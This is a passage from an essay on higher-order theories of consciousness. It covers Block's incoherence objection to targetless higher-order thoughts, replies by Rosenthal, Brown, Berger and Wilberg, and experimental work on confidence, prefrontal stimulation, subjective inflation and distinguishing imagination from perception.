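Rosenthal gives the example of dental patients who feel pain when the drilling starts even though the tooth has no working nerve left. Once the dentist explains this and resumes drilling, they feel only the vibration and hear the noise. He proposes that fear, together with the noise and vibration, makes the patients think they are in pain, and that this thought is enough for them to feel it.

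There are at least two other explanations. The patients may be imagining pain vividly, or their expectation of pain may cause a real first-order pain, in a reversal of the placebo effect. The dead nerve rules out a signal from the tooth, but not the brain response that such a signal would normally cause. The effect of the dentist's explanation doesn't help to decide between these accounts, because hearing it would change what patients think, imagine and expect. Recordings of brain activity might help, if researchers could agree on what activity indicates a first-order pain and then found none while a patient was wincing.

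### Block's charge of incoherence

In "The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct" (2011), Ned Block used targetless states to make a more formal objection. He aimed it at *ambitious* higher-order theories, which try to explain phenomenal consciousness. The proposal that self-monitoring explains how experience feels is clearly ambitious. *Phenomenally HOT* contrasts such theories with *modest* ones, which only describe what it is for a person to be aware of one of her states. A modest theorist can agree with Block that a sensation may feel like something when the person having it is not aware of it in this way.

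Applied to Rosenthal's theory, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a suitable higher-order thought is enough for a person to be in a conscious state.
2. A state is conscious only if the person has a suitable higher-order thought about it.
3. Someone has the thought "I am seeing scarlet", but she has no perception of scarlet and no further thought about that thought.

The first claim implies that she is in a conscious state, but the second implies that she has no state that could be the conscious one, because the perception doesn't exist and she has no thought about the thought. If the premises are a fair statement of the theory, the theory contradicts itself. This objection is more damaging than the complaint that targetless experience is hard to believe, because it doesn't rely on intuitions about what the person feels.

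Block also argued that a mere thought of being in pain should not matter to us as pain does. Severe pain is awful, and it agitates people and makes them desperate for it to stop. It would be remarkable if an unconscious thought about a pain had all these effects when there was no pain.

Lycan's own example of targetless pain seems to help Block here. Some patients on morphine say that their pain feels just as it did but that they no longer care about it. Lycan suggested that they may represent themselves as being in pain without having the first-order pain. If so, the pain they still feel isn't awful, as Block would predict. The dental patients do seem to suffer, but they were frightened before the drill touched them, and their fear could be causing the distress.

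Rosenthal could separate how awful a pain feels from what it makes a person do. The thought that one is in terrible pain might explain the feeling, while the urge to escape would come from the first-order pain. He would then have to accept that someone could feel agony without any urge to end it. This is coherent, but much harder to accept than a mistake about whether a card looks scarlet or blue.

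### Consciousness as mental appearance

Rosenthal replies to the charge of incoherence that the conscious state is the perception of scarlet, even if that perception doesn't exist. People often ascribe properties to things that don't exist. Lau and Brown illustrate this with someone who wrongly believes that a colleague has written a letter of complaint about a university policy. He can say what the letter is about even though there is no letter. Similarly, calling the missing perception conscious just means that the higher-order thought describes the person as having it.

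This makes the theory consistent, but it leaves unclear what has the feel, which is supposed to be real. The letter is about university policy only according to the person who believes in it, and the missing perception of scarlet would likewise be conscious only according to the thought.

Weisberg (2011) responds by questioning Block's idea of what it is like to have an experience. Block had accused him of abusing the notion, and Weisberg accepts the charge. He argues that higher-order theory explains what it is like in the sense that matters, and that the theory looks incoherent only to someone who accepts Block's sense. Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that if it seems to someone in the right way that she is in pain, that seeming is a conscious pain, and no further feel could be missing.

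The reply shows that much of the dispute depends on each side's starting point. Block starts from experiences as states with a feel of their own, so a seeming without an experience strikes him as empty. Rosenthal and Weisberg start from how things seem to the subject. Neither starting point refutes the other, but Block can still ask them to explain why pain is awful, because pain's effects on thought and behaviour do not depend on how anyone uses the phrase "what it is like".

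### No target, no experience

Gennaro and Jonah Wilberg avoid the contradiction by rejecting Block's first premise, so that a higher-order thought without a target produces no experience. Gennaro can't answer Block by calling his theory modest. A review of his 2012 book *The Consciousness Paradox* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews classes him as an ambitious theorist, because by a "conscious state" he means one that it is like something to be in. Gennaro argues that higher-order theory set out to explain what makes a first-order state conscious, so there has to be such a state. He also finds it odd that an unconscious thought could produce the same experience by itself.

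Wilberg reaches the same conclusion by treating consciousness as a property that a higher-order thought gives to a particular mental state. A state that does not exist cannot be given a property. He adds that the thought must represent its target at least roughly accurately, and that the target is conscious only in the respects that the thought represents accurately. His evidence is the experience of having an author's name on the tip of one's tongue. One is aware of knowing the name, but the knowledge that it is Joyce is not conscious. Wilberg explains this by saying that the higher-order thought leaves out the detail that distinguishes this knowledge from other knowledge.

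Wilberg's rule gives sensible results for small errors but stranger ones for large errors. If the monitor represents a scarlet card as crimson, the person consciously sees a red card but not its exact shade. In the kind of example Wilberg uses for large errors, someone sees a red apple but has the thought that she is seeing a green one. He holds that she consciously perceives an apple but does not consciously perceive its colour. It is hard to picture an apple that looks no colour at all, especially as she will say that it looks green.

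Berger's main objection in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* is that when someone reports seeing a red apple, both ordinary people and experimenters take the report as good evidence that she consciously sees one, without first checking which visual states she is in. Wilberg replies that reports can mislead, since a person may unwittingly make up a story about her experience. Berger answers that if she consciously works out a theory about herself, she can still compare it with how things seem to her. If she applies the theory unconsciously, he adds, it may be what makes things seem that way.

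Berger also denies that the tip-of-the-tongue case supports a requirement of accuracy. The person correctly thinks that she knows the author's name, but has no thought that she knows the name is Joyce. The example suggests that people are conscious of what their higher-order thoughts describe, a view that Rosenthal and Wilberg share.

Treating targetless thoughts differently from mistaken ones raises a further problem. Suppose the monitor keeps registering a strong scarlet signal while the visual response fades from (8, 4, 0, 0) to (4, 2, 0, 0), then (2, 1, 0, 0), and finally to nothing. For most of this time the monitor misrepresents a weak response, but by the end it has no response to misrepresent. On Wilberg's account, the person's experience of scarlet should disappear at some point, although nothing about how things seem to her has changed. He could say that the experience fades gradually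 as the thought becomes less accurate. That would be less arbitrary, but she would still be unable to notice it fading.

### Whether the feel belongs to the person or the monitor

Another reply to Block's argument is Berger's, which holds that consciousness is a property of the person rather than of her mental states. On this view, calling a perception conscious is a loose way of saying that someone is aware of herself as having it. A person can be aware of herself *as* seeing scarlet when she isn't, just as she can think of herself as being late when she is early. Since the person exists even if the perception doesn't, there is still something that is conscious.

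Berger's proposal resolves the contradiction but not the problem of awfulness, because Block can still ask why a thought should put the *person* in a state that matters so much to her. It also leaves open which of her states is responsible for her feeling scarlet, and when the thought has no target, the thought is the only candidate.

Brown, in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, concludes that the higher-order state is itself the phenomenally conscious one. (HOROR stands for "higher-order representation of a representation".) He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from state-consciousness, which Block's argument conflates. To be *state-conscious*, a state needs only to have a suitable higher-order representation about it. When someone looks at the scarlet card in the ordinary way, her perception is state-conscious and her higher-order thought is phenomenally conscious. In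 a targetless case, she has the phenomenally conscious thought without a state-conscious perception, which is not a contradiction because the two properties belong to different states.

The thought represents the person as seeing scarlet and does not represent itself, so this isn't a self-representational theory. Brown thinks his view explains why an experience always seems to belong to someone, since its content is that *I* am seeing scarlet. But he also has to accept two surprising claims, that the perception of scarlet never feels like anything, even in ordinary seeing, and that people have phenomenally conscious states they are not aware of being in, namely the higher-order thoughts. He answers that physics has forced people to accept stranger things, such as the absence of absolute simultaneity. That is a fair warning against relying on intuition, but physicists had strong independent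 evidence for relativity, and Brown needs comparable evidence for his theory.

Rosenthal rejected the proposal in 2022. He holds that the first-order state is the qualitatively conscious one, and that Brown confuses a necessary condition for this consciousness with the conscious state itself. In his view, there is rarely anything it is like to be in the higher-order state. He is right that a necessary condition for something need not be the thing itself, just as a candle needs oxygen to burn but the oxygen is not a candle. But this argument works better for ordinary seeing than for the problem case, in which the first-order state doesn't exist. There, Rosenthal must either appeal again to a state that is conscious only according to a thought, or agree with Berger that the person is what is conscious.

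In their joint chapter, Berger and Brown treat both of their proposals as acceptable ways of understanding Rosenthal's theory. The choice between them makes little difference to how an experience feels, because on either proposal a person whose monitor mistakenly registers blue experiences blue.

### Hallucinations without the primary visual cortex

Lau and Brown offer real examples of targetless states as evidence *for* higher-order theories. Their most dramatic example is a rare form of *Charles Bonnet syndrome*, a condition in which people with damage to the visual system have vivid hallucinations, often of faces, objects or complicated patterns. In the rare form, the damage includes the primary visual cortex. Block has favoured the view that conscious vision requires other visual areas to send signals back to this region. If he is right, these patients lack the first-order states that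 their experiences would need.

Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome are generally clear-headed. Many can describe what they see in detail, and they accept that it results from a problem with their vision. Lau and Brown therefore think it outlandish to say that the patients only believe they are having visual experiences. Some philosophers make a similar claim about dreams, that people create the experience when they recall the dream after waking. Faulty memory is a much less plausible explanation for Charles Bonnet hallucinations, because an experimenter can question the patient while they are happening.

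A better reply for critics is to accept the experiences and attribute them to first-order states elsewhere in the visual cortex. None of the patients had lost all of it, and areas beyond the primary visual cortex respond to faces and shapes, the kinds of thing the patients report seeing. Lau and Brown count activity in these areas as first-order, so the hallucinations may have first-order targets. The same applies to a patient who experienced movement when researchers magnetically stimulated his brain, despite damage to the relevant part of his primary visual cortex.

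Lau and Brown respond that this reply would create a problem for Block in particular. Block thinks that the biology of a first-order state matters to whether it feels like anything, and two-way signalling with the primary visual cortex looked like a suitable biological process. Without it, he has to explain how activity in the other areas that produces experience differs from activity there that does not. This is a reasonable demand, but other first-order theorists are not committed to Block's view about biology, and Block has said that he is not committed to the primary visual cortex.

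These cases are good evidence against the view that conscious vision requires feedback to the primary visual cortex, but much weaker evidence for experience without any first-order state. Lau and Brown seem to recognise this, since they are most confident about the first conclusion. They also rely on people's tendency to overrate what they see at the edge of vision or without attention, where the visual response is weak but present.

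They consider a compromise in which the monitor and the response together determine the feel, as force and mass together determine an object's acceleration. The higher-order state has content like "I am vividly perceiving whatever that visual state represents", so the monitor supplies the vividness and the response supplies the colour. With the scarlet card, the monitor could misrepresent how strong the response is, but it could not represent the colour as blue. Without a response, the person would have a sense of seeing a colour, but no particular one.

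This *joint-determination* view gives the response pattern a part in the character of experience. It also allows for colours too finely graded for the prefrontal cortex to represent. But Charles Bonnet patients can often name exactly what they see, so a defender must suppose that they still have some first-order response. Brown adds that it is hard to see how pointing at a state could bring its colour into experience. He asks why, if the scarlet look comes from the visual response, the response has no scarlet look when nothing points at it.

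### What the scarlet response is still for

On Rosenthal's view and Brown's, two people with the same higher-order thoughts have experiences that feel the same, whatever their visual systems are doing. The scarlet pattern still guides the hand that matches the card to the thread, lets people guess a colour they deny seeing, and normally causes the thought "I am seeing scarlet". People may also need to have had such responses to acquire the concept of scarlet, although Lau and Brown compare this contribution to the retina's, which nobody thinks is part of how scarlet looks.

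None of this makes the pattern's place on the sensory map part of what the person feels. If the monitor alone determines how an experience feels, that feel depends on the monitor's own map, which is made up of the similarities it can register. Rosenthal's counts of just noticeable differences include discriminations that people make without awareness, so the counts describe how colours feel only to the extent that the monitor's map matches the sensory one. If the monitor's map were coarser, a person would feel fewer shades than the counts suggest.

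The sensory responses may also determine what the monitor's states mean. Suppose that, from birth, a person's monitor entered the state we have been calling "registering blue" whenever, and only when, her visual system produced the scarlet pattern. This hardly seems to be a mistake. Since the state always accompanies the scarlet pattern and leads her to say that she sees scarlet, it is presumably how her monitor registers scarlet. The monitor can misregister one card only because it usually registers others correctly.

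On this account, the response pattern matters because it gave the monitor's states their meanings. Once the states have those meanings, they can occur without the responses. If Rosenthal or Brown is right, a person whose visual cortex stopped responding tomorrow could go on seeing scarlet exactly as before, as long as her monitor kept producing the right thoughts.

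## Experiments that separate monitoring from response

Rosenthal's and Brown's claim would be easier to judge if an experimenter could change what someone's monitor registers without changing her visual system. Suppose a woman is looking at the scarlet card and her visual neurons produce the usual (8, 4, 0, 0). The experimenter shifts her monitor so that it registers crimson's place on the map. He checks that the visual pattern hasn't changed and that she can tell neighbouring reds apart as well as before, then asks how the card looks. If it now looks crimson, the monitor helps to determine the quality of her experience. If it still looks scarlet, the monitor doesn't explain how the response feels, though it may explain why the response is felt at all.

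Even in this ideal test, the shift has to affect only part of the woman's visual field, or begin while she is watching, so that she can notice a change. If the experimenter shifted the monitor in the same way for every colour, she would still match the scarlet card to a scarlet patch, because both would look different to her by the same amount. Her answer also passes through the monitor, so Malach could say that the experimenter had changed only her beliefs about how the card looked. No experiment that relies on reports can fully rule this out, though the interpretation would be strained if the change surprised her.

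Experimenters rarely ask participants about the quality of an experience. Many ask about *presence* (did you see anything?) or *confidence* (how sure are you that your answer was right?), and some ask about *vividness* (how clear or strong was it?). A person's confidence that a card is scarlet can change while its colour looks the same, so a change in confidence may reveal little about how the experience feels.

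### Equal performance, different reports

In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham studied people who did equally well in two conditions of a visual task but reported different levels of visibility. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* uses the name *relative blindsight* for cases where performance is the same but confidence differs. In *absolute* blindsight, people perform well with no awareness at all. Matching performance removes a confound, because any difference in the brain between seeing well and seeing badly might reflect better processing of the stimulus rather than awareness.

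But performance can be equal even when the neural responses differ. In the four-neuron example, $d'$ for scarlet and crimson is about 1.4. If a second condition doubled both every response and the noise, $d'$ would stay the same. The woman would name the cards equally well in both conditions, but her visual neurons would fire twice as strongly in the second. If she reported seeing more in that condition, a first-order theorist could explain this by the stronger response, without appealing to the monitor.

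This problem affects much of the later work. Rahnev (2026), in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, counts well over 50 studies from the past 15 years in which confidence and accuracy did not change together in a perceptual task. In a typical one, Koizumi and colleagues overlaid a left-tilted grating on a right-tilted one and asked people which had the higher contrast. People were more confident when both gratings were strong than when both were weak, but no more accurate. The visual responses presumably differed between the two conditions because the stimuli did.

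Other studies change confidence without changing the stimulus. Van Marcke and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants false feedback during training, telling some that they had done better than other people and some that they had done worse. This changed their confidence in a later test but not their accuracy. Confidence also "leaks" from one trial to the next, so an easy trial makes people surer of their answer on the following one, even if the two tasks are quite different. These experiments come close to the ideal test in one way, because they change people's assessment of their perception while their performance stays the same. But hardly anyone would conclude that praise makes a grating look different, so these results are a good reason not to treat confidence as a measure of how experience feels.

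Adding a direct question about monitoring, such as how visible a stimulus was, may change the response that the experimenter wanted to hold fixed. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* describes experiments in which priming disappeared once people had to rate the visibility of the stimuli as well as do the priming task, probably because the extra task took up attention.

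### Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

A more direct way to change the monitor is to interfere with the part of the brain that might contain it. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS), a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that disturb activity in the cortex beneath it. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied a form of TMS called theta-burst stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobes. They reported that people became less aware of how well they were doing on a perceptual task, while their performance stayed constant.

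As with the betting networks, a change in confidence may be a matter of caution or of telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone names the card correctly on 80 of 100 trials. The table gives invented results for her before stimulation, after a change that makes her more cautious, and after one that scrambles her confidence:

| | High confidence when right (of 80) | High confidence when wrong (of 20) | Total high confidence | $d'$ of confidence |
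|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64 | 4 | 68 | 1.7 |
| More cautious | 52 | 2 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Scrambled | 58 | 10 | 68 | 0.6 |

The scrambled person is as confident overall as before, but her confidence is now a much poorer guide to whether she is right. According to Rahnev, studies that suppress the area before the task begins, such as that of Rounis and colleagues, typically leave average confidence unchanged and often change how closely confidence follows accuracy. So they resemble the bottom row.

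The result has been hard to reproduce. *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2017) reports two attempts. The first experiment compared separate groups of people given stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex or a control site. The second tested only the prefrontal site and compared each person's results with their own, which removes differences between people as a source of error. Neither experiment found any impairment.

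Ruby and colleagues replied that whether this kind of stimulation reliably impairs awareness depends on the details of the method, and that the more important question is what the prefrontal cortex does. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor and his co-authors agreed, and denied that they had ever ruled out a role for the area. They had suggested several explanations for their null result. The prefrontal cortex may not be needed to produce the contents of experience, the network may adapt to the stimulation within seconds, or stimulation at safe levels may be too weak to affect a subtle task. The last two explanations make the null result less damaging to higher-order theories, but they also make the theories harder to test with this method.

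Later evidence gives more support to the link between the prefrontal cortex and confidence. In *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, each participant received 20 seconds of theta-burst stimulation (300 pulses) over the lateral prefrontal cortex in one session and over an area for touch in another. After each session, participants saw faces for about 17 milliseconds, at six levels of contrast, and judged their orientation or emotion. The researchers concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex supports people's awareness of how well they perceive faces. In *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) still called the evidence from stimulation inconsistent when they registered the plan for a new test.

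Stimulation during each trial has changed the level of confidence itself. Rahnev reports two experiments on the same part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In the first, a train of three pulses lowered confidence without affecting accuracy. In the second, a single pulse raised confidence at a range of times between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, again without affecting accuracy. The opposite effects are encouraging because researchers expect the train to inhibit the cortex and the single pulse to excite it. If the pulses had merely distracted people, both should have pushed confidence the same way.

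A pulse over the visual cortex, by contrast, makes people less accurate but more confident, probably because it adds noise to the visual response and people don't allow for it. Together with the prefrontal results, this is decent evidence that the brain's assessment of a perception is partly separate from the perception. The prefrontal experiments also come closer to the ideal test than most, because they act on a candidate for the monitor and leave performance unchanged. But all these experiments measured confidence, so a monitor that tracks only reliability would explain the results. Participants didn't have to report how things looked to them, for example whether a red looked more like crimson.

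### Damage and recordings at the front of the brain

Brain damage can permanently remove part of a monitor. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) studied patients with damage to the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex. The patients were worse at assessing their own perceptual judgments but could still assess their memories. Trouble understanding or using the confidence scale should have affected both tasks, so it is unlikely to explain the result. A theory of perceptual monitoring would predict an impairment specific to perception, but the impairment found here was in confidence. It would bear on subjective quality only if things also looked different to the patients.

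*A little history goes a long way* argues more broadly that signals must reach the prefrontal cortex for a person to be aware of them. It cites brain scans of a patient with blindsight in only part of the visual field, whose prefrontal cortex was more active when the patient consciously saw a stimulus than when a stimulus fell in the blind part. It also describes experiments in which Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal and parietal areas on one side of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the same areas on the other side. The monkeys behaved as if permanently blind, although much of their visual cortex was intact.

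The monkeys' behaviour is striking, but the experiment is far from the ideal test, in which performance stays the same. An animal whose visual cortex can't send information to the areas that plan its actions will act blind whatever it experiences. The scans have a milder problem. The patient could presumably do more with a stimulus in the sighted part of the field, so the extra activity might reflect those uses.

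Activity in the prefrontal cortex might also come from preparing to report an experience. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from electrodes inside people's heads during a task designed to reduce the influence of preparing a movement. Activity related to awareness still appeared in the prefrontal cortex, mostly in its middle lateral part, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. This is so early that a late decision about what to report is an unlikely explanation. The finding does not show that the activity was necessary for seeing the stimulus, and it concerns whether an experience is present rather than how it feels. Bor and his co-authors, however, point to *no-report* studies, in which people see stimuli without having to report them, and which cast doubt on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as a source of conscious contents.

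*An embarrassment of richnesses* denies that the prefrontal cortex is the basis of what people experience. A patient who could no longer judge her own accuracy but still sorted and matched colours normally would fit this view well. A higher-order theorist could answer that her surviving prefrontal tissue still does the necessary monitoring, or that sorting and matching test performance rather than how the experience feels. The second answer is harder to defend if the patient adds that the colours look just the same as before. Lau and Brown accept what patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome report seeing, so they would need a good reason to reject her report.

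Stimulating the prefrontal cortex with implanted electrodes would be more precise than TMS. Malach's local account predicts that this should not change how a colour looks, but finding no change would be only weak evidence for the account. In the four-neuron example, the experimenter would have to lower one value by 2 and raise another by 2 to turn the monitor's scarlet into crimson. A current that drives thousands of neurons at once is much more likely to scramble the monitor's code, or leave it unchanged, than to make such a specific change. If a current did make scarlet look crimson while activity in the visual cortex stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against Malach's account.

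### Seeing too much at the edge of vision

People see detail and colour poorly at the edge of the visual field, yet the whole scene seems detailed and colourful. Higher-order theorists have proposed that the monitor overrates these weak responses, an effect called *subjective inflation*. Odegaard, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Inflation versus filling-in*, distinguish it from filling-in, where the visual system itself supplies the missing content. With inflation, the content may be weak or absent, and the person overestimates how well she sees.

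In the basic experiment, people say whether a grating has appeared, either at a place they are attending to or at one they are not. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* reports that people are more likely to say "yes" at the unattended place even when their sensitivity is the same, and that Solovey and colleagues found the same bias at the edge of vision compared with the centre. In a driving simulator, people showed a similar bias when judging the colour of pedestrians' clothing at unattended places.

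One explanation is that the monitor assumes the wrong amount of noise, as Winter and Peters proposed in a model of 2022. An invented example shows how this works. At the attended place, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a grating adds 1.5 to the activity. At the unattended place the noise is 2, so the experimenter uses a stronger grating that adds 3, which keeps $d'$ at 1.5. The person says "seen" whenever the activity goes above 2, wherever it occurs:

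| | "Seen" with no grating (%) | "Seen" with a grating (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 2 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Unattended | 16 | 69 | 1.5 |

The observer reports more than twice as many gratings at the unattended place as at the attended one, and seven times as many when none is present, although she is no better at detecting them. A monitor that accounted for the extra noise at the unattended place would have set a higher standard for reporting a grating there.

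However, the example doesn't need a separate monitor, because Malach's account gives exactly the same table if his threshold for experience is 2 everywhere. Similarly, *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that a person who gives a false alarm may really have an illusory experience of a grating. Her experience would then differ from the stimulus but contain no less than it seems to. Knotts takes a middle position in a doctoral dissertation, arguing that experience is sparse but inflated so that it *feels* rich. It is hard to see how an experiment that counts "yes" answers could decide between these descriptions.

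The findings on confidence are also mixed. Odegaard and colleagues found that people were overconfident about stimuli at the edge of vision when these were crowded by other items. But Rahnev cites one study that found no gap between confidence and accuracy at 10 to 40 degrees from the centre of gaze, another that found underconfidence, and a recent one that found overconfidence when people categorised whole scenes. He concludes that the bias towards saying "seen" is well supported but that the question of confidence remains open. Since the two measures give different results, inflation is probably not a single error that the monitor makes about everything outside the focus of attention.

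### Telling imagination from perception

Lau's perceptual reality monitor has to distinguish seeing from imagining, and Nadine Dijkstra, Fleming and their colleagues have studied how people do this. Their first experiment revisited the *Perky effect*, in which people mistake a faint real image for something they are imagining. Earlier attempts to replicate it had given mixed results, partly because people who go through many trials work out what the experimenter is looking for. Dijkstra avoided this by testing each participant only once (Quanta Magazine, *Is It Real or Imagined?*, 2023).

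In a later brain-imaging study, participants imagined sets of diagonal lines, and on some trials Dijkstra projected real lines without telling them. Scientific American reports that participants found their imagery more vivid when a matching real pattern was present. The main result, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), was that people's judgments about what was real depended on the combined strength of the activity that imagining and seeing produced in the fusiform gyrus, a high-level visual area on the underside of the brain. Dijkstra told Live Science that activity there predicted whether people thought something was real, regardless of whether it was.

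Suppose that imagining the lines usually produces a signal of 3, a faint real pattern produces 4, and people judge the lines to be real when the total goes above 6. People who only imagine the lines will usually say, correctly, that nothing was there. If the faint pattern is also present, the total is 7, so they say the lines are real. But someone whose imagination alone produces 6.5 on one trial will wrongly say the lines are real. When a real pattern is present, its signal will also make her imagery seem stronger than it is. This rule accounts for both the confusions and the change in vividness.

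When participants mistook imagined lines for real ones, the fusiform gyrus and the anterior insula, a region towards the front of the brain, both became active (Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?*). Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, take the study to show that higher regions monitor the signals in the fusiform gyrus. That is a natural interpretation, but the study did not change the monitoring while holding the sensory response fixed. Sensory activity was stronger when people said "real", so a first-order theorist can say that strong activity makes an experience seem real and that the insula only receives the resulting signal. Participants also only judged whether lines were present and rated their vividness, so the study did not measure any other aspect of how the lines looked.

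A monitor that used strength alone would also not need a special signal about where an image came from, and higher-order theorists disagree about whether the brain has one. *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possibilities. Lau's theory implies a dedicated signal for reality, Fleming's model uses vividness as the main cue, and a theory like Brown's puts the content of the experience into the higher-order state as well.

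To look for a dedicated signal, Ekhlasi and colleagues used two public sets of brain scans of people seeing and imagining objects. They applied a computer method that shifts and stretches the patterns for imagined objects until, as a group, they resemble the patterns for seen ones. For example, if a region's activity is 10 for anything seen and 4 for anything imagined, adding 6 to the imagined values makes the two groups match perfectly, but it doesn't help identify *which* object the person imagined. They searched for regions that behaved like this and found candidates in the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex, the upper parietal cortex and the left visual cortex. They present these as places to test the three theories, so the result doesn't yet favour any of them. A region that differs between seeing and imagining might also reflect something like effort, since imagining an object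 takes more work than looking at one.

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses an argument by D'Aloisio-Montilla about how much people see at a glance. The argument uses evidence from people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will. After a display of many items disappears, a late cue can help people compare one of the items with a new display. Those who think that experience *overflows*, meaning that it contains more than people can access, say that people had experienced all the items. According to D'Aloisio-Montilla, their opponents have to say that people consult a mental image. But people with aphantasia detect changes as well as anyone else, so he concludes that images are not the explanation. A later assessment criticized the argument for combining two experimental tasks that differ in important ways.

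Aphantasia could test monitoring more directly. When someone with aphantasia tries to picture a scarlet card, her visual cortex might produce no pattern for scarlet, or it might produce a normal one that her monitor rejects or fails to register. In the second case, the response would occur without the feel of picturing scarlet. To identify such cases, researchers would need to match people with and without aphantasia for task performance and for the strength and detail of the pattern. Good performance alone does not distinguish the two possibilities, because people can often solve imagery tasks with words or rules.

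### Adversarial collaborations

In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and commit to predictions before they see the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes the best-known one in this field, the Cogitate study of 2025. It tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unified causal structure. The study did not test higher-order theories, but one of its results is relevant to them. The prefrontal cortex represented some aspects of what people consciously saw only to a limited degree, and the researchers say that their findings also challenge other theories that make the same predictions. This result challenges a theory like Brown's, in which the higher-order state has to contain all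 the detail of the experience, more than one in which the monitor only points to a visual response.

Block and Lau had earlier planned a joint project to test first-order theories against higher-order ones. The John Templeton Foundation describes it as three experiments using magnetic stimulation and two kinds of brain imaging. A larger project began in December 2020. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* lists the theories as Lau's, Brown's, and *recurrent processing theory*, Victor Lamme's view that a person becomes aware of a stimulus when signals pass back and forth within the visual system.

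One of the project's two experiments concerns change blindness. Block thinks that people may consciously see the features that change but fail to conceptualise them in a way that allows comparison. He associates higher-order theories with the view that people don't see those features at all. The team has published three experiments on pictures that change very slowly. People who kept missing the change had a precise memory of the display that soon faded, and a longer-lasting one that was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. So even if they had compared their memories, they would have learned little about the change. A memory can be coarse whether the experience was rich or sparse, so these findings don't decide between the theories, as the project's director, Biyu He, says.

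The other experiment concerns inflation. Its first behavioural results weakly support higher-order theory, according to He in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025). Block, who opposes that theory, agrees that inflation at the edge of vision is real. But Rahnev describes a 2025 preprint from an adversarial collaboration, by Tian, Denison and colleagues, as finding that attention raises a stimulus's visibility more than it raises accuracy, which sounds like the reverse of inflation. Both effects might exist. Okubo, Nishida and Miyoshi propose that attention makes a stimulus appear more intense, while inflation affects what people are not attending to. Neither side can claim much from inflation until researchers settle which effect dominates and when.

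The imaging part of this project should help because it measures visual responses directly. Epstein, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Attention enhances figure-ground segmentation signals in visual cortex*, scanned 27 people in four sessions each. Four patches of texture appeared for a quarter of a second, one in each corner of the screen, and some contained an oval whose lines tilted the opposite way from the background. A cue told participants which corner to attend to, and they reported the oval's orientation and how visible it was. Attention increased the response to the oval and reduced the response to its background. The visibility results were still to come, but attention clearly changes the visual response, and perhaps the monitor too. Researchers who want to attribute a difference in visibility to monitoring must therefore show that it remains when the visual responses are equal.

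Another collaboration, ETHOS, began in 2024 and tests higher-order theories against one another. Fleming and Cleeremans lead it but are not running the experiments, because their own theories are among those being tested. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), one planned experiment will use adaptation to find out whether higher-order states are detailed or sparse, and another will compare perception with imagination. The most relevant experiment here is planned by Zoltan Dienes, who will use hypnosis to make people see a red apple as green and then examine whether the higher-order representation has changed.

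This design is the closest of these to the ideal test, and the only one that tests what colour an experience seems to have. Suppose a hypnotised woman says that the apple looks green while her visual cortex responds just as it does to red. Rosenthal's and Brown's theories allow them to say that she experiences green. If her visual cortex instead shifts towards its response to green, the result is much less interesting, because hypnosis has worked like vivid imagining and a first-order theory explains the result equally well. This is a real possibility, since Dijkstra's results show that imagining and seeing add up in the same visual area.

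The woman might also say "green" just because she has accepted the suggestion. Dienes could ask other people to pretend, and check whether her reports differ from theirs in ways a pretender would not think of. He could also test her on pairs of barely different reds. If the apple really looks green to her because her monitor has moved the whole range of reds to another part of its map, she should still be able to tell those reds apart, but describe them as different greens.

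## The explanatory gap that remains

Suppose the ideal experiment succeeds, and altering a woman's higher-order monitor changes how the scarlet card looks to her while her visual system responds as before.

The self-monitoring account would then explain several features of her experience. She finds scarlet more like crimson than like blue because her monitor registers the two reds at neighbouring places. She struggles to describe scarlet because the monitor distinguishes far more places than she has words for, and because it passes on only the place, not the neural activity behind it. Her experience seems private because the monitor is connected to her visual system and to nobody else's. She can therefore find out how she is responding without watching herself, while a friend would have to watch her or scan her brain. She says "it looks scarlet" because the monitor's output reaches the parts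 of her brain that control speech.

None of these explanations refers to how anything feels. A machine with the same connections would group the colours as she does, run out of words where she does and produce the same sentence. So someone could accept the whole account and still ask why registering a place on a map should feel like anything.

Kleiner derives an explanatory gap from the privacy and ineffability of experience. People cannot jointly refer to the aspects of experience that he calls qualia, so they cannot refer to them in a scientific model either. Self-monitoring might explain this limit on what science can describe, since each monitor has access to only one brain. But explaining why we cannot compare our experiences would not explain why we have them.

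### Heat, pain and the look of scarlet

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" by comparing the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres (nerve fibres that carry pain signals).

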